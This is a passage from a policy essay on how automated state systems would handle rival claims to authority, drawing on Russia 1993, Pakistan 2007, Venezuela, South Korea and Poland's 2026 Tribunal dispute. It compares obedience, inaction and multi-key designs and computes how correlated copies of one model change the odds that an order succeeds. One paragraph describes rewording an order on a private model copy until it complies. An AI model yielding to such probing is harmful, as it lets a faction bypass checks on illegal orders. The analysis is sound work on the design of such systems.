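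The rule of waiting for publication in the official journal works better against a leader who acts in haste. Castillo announced the dissolution of Congress on television, but no decree with a minister's signature appeared, so a system following the rule would not have acted against Congress. This protection is worth having, but a president who has a loyal minister and controls the journal can get around it in about an hour.

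In Pakistan, a system that obeyed the highest court's latest order would have changed sides within three days, although obeying a court sounds safer because it hears argument and gives reasons. On Saturday 3 November 2007, seven Supreme Court judges told every official to ignore Pervez Musharraf's emergency orders, and on Tuesday a new bench of the Court declared the seven judges' order void. The system would have had to accept the new judges as the Supreme Court before following their ruling, and their authority was the point in dispute.

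An automated administration might never have received the first ruling, because it would normally take court orders from the registry's database. Musharraf's side controlled the registry by that Sunday, so in practice the rule would have had the same effect as the credentials rule.

In Venezuela, a system under this rule would have followed the disputed Tribunal throughout. It would have treated the Assembly's acts as void, paid out the disputed budget and, for three days in 2017, recognised the Constitutional Chamber as the legislature. A human official might have been embarrassed or disbelieving enough to wait those few days, but the rule would not have allowed the system to wait.

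The rule gives no single answer for Poland in 2026. On 10 November the Supreme Court annulled Korwin-Piotrowska's suspension of Święczkowski. She replied that only the Tribunal's disciplinary court could review a suspension, according to Rzeczpospolita's *List Anny Korwin-Piotrowskiej. Chce od NBP dostępu do kont TK*. On 26 November a disciplinary panel upheld the suspension. An automated administration would have obeyed Święczkowski if its programmer had entered "Supreme Court" as the highest court, and Korwin-Piotrowska if the programmer had entered "Constitutional Tribunal".

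### Reading the constitution or predicting the court

The text rule would have had its most dramatic effect in Russia. Under Article 121-6, every ministry, telephone exchange and television transmitter would have stopped carrying out Boris Yeltsin's orders while he was still announcing Decree 1400, hours before Alexander Rutskoi took the oath. That might have prevented the shelling of the parliament building, but it would also have removed an elected president without a hearing, under an article that even the Constitutional Court's majority disagreed about using. Yeltsin would presumably have known how the machines worked, so he might not have issued the decree, or might have replaced the software first.

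Honduras had a similar clause in Article 239. Two automated systems could both have applied its text and reached different conclusions. One might have read Zelaya's plan for a constituent assembly as a proposal to lift the ban on a second term, and stopped obeying him in November 2008. The other might have noted that his survey question did not mention re-election.

A system that applies a constitution also needs facts, and rival authorities often dispute those facts. In Poland in April 2026, they disagreed about whether four judges held office. After the four took their oath in parliament, the government treated them as judges of the Tribunal. Zbigniew Bogucki, the head of the president's office, said that taking the oath there amounted to giving up the post, according to Anews' *Poland heads for constitutional crisis as gov’t bypasses president on judge swearing-in* (2026).

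The assembly of 3 November 2026 raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Korwin-Piotrowska's supporters held that eight judges made a quorum, and exactly eight attended. One of them, Maciej Taborowski, was reportedly still on the bar's list of practising advocates at the time. Super Express' *Ten błąd sędziego może wywrócić sytuację w TK. Czy Święczkowskiemu się upiecze?* reports that the bar decided on 25 November to remove him, with effect from 2 November. If being on the list disqualified him, a machine that checked it during the meeting would have counted seven judges and declared the assembly void, while one that checked after 25 November would have counted eight. Taborowski says he had done everything required of him, and the constitutional lawyer Marcin Wiącek argues that a judge waiting for removal from the list breaks no rule. The quorum matters because the assembly drew by lot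 the disciplinary panels that would hear the cases against Święczkowski and his deputy.

If the system predicts how the final court will rule, it has less of this reading to do. Prediction works well where everyone knows which court will be final and trusts it, and it gives the right answer in Peru in 2022 and in both South Korean cases. In Peru in 2019, the Tribunal later split four to three, so a well-calibrated forecast would have put the odds close to even. In Warsaw, even opponents of Law and Justice's treatment of the Tribunal disagreed with one another. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights called the legal basis for Korwin-Piotrowska's order doubtful, while former presidents of the Tribunal called the change of leadership necessary, as iDNES.cz's *Bývalí předsedové polského ústavního soudu podpořili změny ve vedení* reports.

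A more basic difficulty is that the machines would help determine which court is final. In November 2007, a system in Pakistan could have predicted from half a century of rulings that the Supreme Court would uphold Musharraf, as it soon did. But the judges who upheld him were sitting only because registrars, police and paymasters treated them as the Court. If every government system had continued to recognise Chief Justice Iftikhar Muhammad Chaudhry, his bench would have sat and ruled against Musharraf. The machine would therefore be partly predicting its own actions and those of its copies, and either prediction would come true if all of them acted on it. Hart's official faces the same circularity, but she is one of thousands, and her choice alone rarely determines the outcome.

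### What waiting would have protected

The inaction rule would have ruled out the tanks in Russia, but its weakness is that it bars only irreversible actions. The system would have allowed cutting off the telephones and electricity in the Moscow parliament building because this was easy to reverse, although it helped Yeltsin a great deal. Closing the gates of the South Korean National Assembly was just as easy to reverse, but members shut outside might have missed the vote. To detect that harm, a system would have had to assess the effect on the vote as well as whether the gates could be reopened.

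In January 2025 the rule would have shielded Yoon from arrest. Custody is irreversible, so a cautious system would have kept the residence closed until someone settled whether the warrant was lawful. His sentence for obstructing the arrest became final in July 2026, about eighteen months later. In Venezuela the rule would have stopped payments under the disputed budget, including the nurses' salaries. Anyone able to prolong a dispute could therefore prevent such a system from acting.

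Poland's central bank, the NBP, followed something close to the inaction rule in November 2026. It held the Tribunal's accounts and received conflicting claims about who could sign for them, from Święczkowski on 2 November and Korwin-Piotrowska on 6 November. On 16 November it announced that it had stopped carrying out the Tribunal's payment orders, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Anna Korwin-Piotrowska komentuje decyzję NBP* (2026). The bank said it had no authority to decide who led the Tribunal.

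The bank's position was reasonable, for the same reasons that Venezuela's gold stayed in its London vault. But the Tribunal had a payroll to meet, and both claimants wrote to the bank demanding access, arguing that staff and retired judges needed their money. Korwin-Piotrowska gave the bank three working days to answer her letter of 24 November.

The government then bypassed the NBP. On 26 November its spokesman said that Prime Minister Donald Tusk had instructed Bank Gospodarstwa Krajowego, a state development bank, to finance the Tribunal with money from the finance minister. Korwin-Piotrowska later announced that the staff had been paid in full for November, as Rzeczpospolita's *Plan z blokadą kont TK przez NBP się nie udał* reports. Neither claimant had won at the NBP, but only Korwin-Piotrowska had the support of a finance minister who could open accounts elsewhere, so the freeze then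 mattered much less to her than to Święczkowski. If an automated treasury had controlled every state account, the government would have had no second bank to use, and the freeze would have left cleaners and court clerks without pay until one claimant gave in.

Waiting also harms people outside the dispute. TVN24's *Sąd dyscyplinarny zdecydował w sprawie Bogdana Święczkowskiego* reports that when the disciplinary panel suspended Święczkowski for twelve months, its presiding judge said about 1,100 cases were pending at the Tribunal, some for more than ten years. She was arguing for his suspension, and most of the backlog must predate that autumn's events, but a system that assigned no cases during the dispute would have added to it.

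### Ten units and one model

The rules matter more when every office runs the same software. Suppose that a president's order succeeds only if ten units all carry it out, and that each unit obeys with a probability of 0.8. If the units decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11 percent. If all ten run one model that decides once for everybody, the chance is 80 percent. Each unit is exactly as obedient as before, and yet the order is more than seven times as likely to succeed.

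The same correlation also makes unanimous refusal more likely. If each unit had a 20 percent chance of refusing, ten independent units would all refuse with a probability of 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Ten copies of one model would all refuse 20 percent of the time, leaving the president with no other unit to turn to.

Which arrangement is safer depends on how many units the president needs and how likely each is to obey. If six of the ten are enough, independent units give him a 97 percent chance, so the single model is the greater obstacle. Separate decisions are most valuable against flagrantly illegal orders, which most officials would refuse. If each unit had a 0.2 probability of obeying such an order, at least six of ten independent units would obey less than 1 percent of the time, but all ten units run by a single model would obey 20 percent of the time.

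The 11 percent figure probably understates how often a human administration would obey, because officials watch one another and do not decide independently. Copies of a model may not all decide the same way, because each may receive different information and many models vary their answers at random. If the ten units made one shared decision on half of all occasions and decided independently on the other half, all of them would obey about 45 percent of the time. If two suppliers each ran five units that shared one decision, all ten would obey 64 percent of the time.

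The 80 percent figure also assumes that whoever gives the order cannot test it on the model first. A president's staff with a copy of the model could try the order in private, reword it until the model agreed, and then send that version to all ten units. Yeltsin could not test his order on his generals this way, and he got their answer in the middle of the night.

### Designs that avoid a single rule

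One remedy is to name an umpire in advance and have the system act on the umpire's certificate, so that it has only one signature to check. An American bank can rely on the Secretary of State's certificate in much the same way under section 25B. The remedy can fail, mainly because the umpire may be one of the parties or one side may reject him. In November 2026 the NBP suggested that Święczkowski and Korwin-Piotrowska take their dispute to court. Money.pl's *„Ekscentryczny” pomysł NBP. Sędziowie TK mówią „nie”* (2026) reports that judges of the Tribunal rejected the idea. Korwin-Piotrowska wrote that the law made the bank's condition impossible to meet.

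Święczkowski had asked for a certificate of his own in April. According to Polityka's *Wojna pozycyjna o Trybunał*, he told the four judges who had taken their oath in parliament that he needed the president's written confirmation of it. He admitted that custom rather than law required this. Only the president could sign the confirmation, and he had refused to hear the oath. The judges returned the next day with a notary's record that the president's office had stamped as received, but Święczkowski still would not let them hear cases. An umpire chosen by statute long before the dispute would be harder to reject, but politicians would have a strong reason to fight over who appointed him.

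Governments could instead require approval from several branches, so that a system would publish, pay or deploy only with keys from, say, the president, parliament and a court. This would have stopped Castillo and Yoon, but it would also give each branch a veto, like the one Nawrocki in effect used when he declined to hear the Polish judges' oaths. Requiring only two of the three keys would remove the veto but let two branches act against the third. In Venezuela, the president and the Tribunal would have outvoted the Assembly every time.

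Requiring several branches to approve an order also helps only if they make their own judgments. If all three branches must approve, and each independently has a 0.8 probability of approving an improper order, the order passes 51 percent of the time. If all three simply accept the same model's answer, the figure rises to 80 percent.

In a third design, the system continues routine work and returns disputed acts to named humans. This is close to Lord Pearce's test in the Rhodesian case, and it would have kept Venezuelan hospitals funded while someone reviewed the payments to the security forces. It fails mainly because whoever controls the building can replace the humans. Rzeczpospolita's *Czyszczenie TK. Wyciekł mail sędzi Korwin-Piotrowskiej* reports that Korwin-Piotrowska emailed the Tribunal's staff to say she had removed the spokeswoman, the acting director of the chancery and the head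 of the president's office from their duties. Święczkowski had appointed the acting director only on 5 October, a few weeks before his suspension. A statute could protect the named officials from dismissal, but the rival claimants would probably disagree about whether those officials had validly taken office.

The system would also have to detect that an act was disputed. If any objection counted as a dispute, an opponent could stop the government by objecting to everything. If the system ignored objections it rated as weak, it would again be interpreting the constitution itself. Enough trained people would also have to remain to take the work back. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun could tell troops not to cross a bridge because he already commanded them and knew what was happening in Seoul that night. An official whom the software alerts once in ten years would have neither advantage.

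Complete logs of who ordered what, and when, would not change who makes the decision, but they would help a court judge it afterwards. They could have shown exactly what Yoon told Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun on the telephone. But a log would not stop anyone from carrying out an order, and after an amnesty like Russia's no criminal court would use it. Whoever wins the dispute also gets the log. Święczkowski has said that the IT employee he suspects may face serious charges, and that work on a law to punish those behind the takeover is far advanced. A full record would give him the name of everyone who changed a password or let a judge through a door. Had he kept control, it would also have given him the names of those who refused orders. Storing copies with both claimants would make the record harder to falsify, but either claimant could then use it to find officials who had disobeyed.
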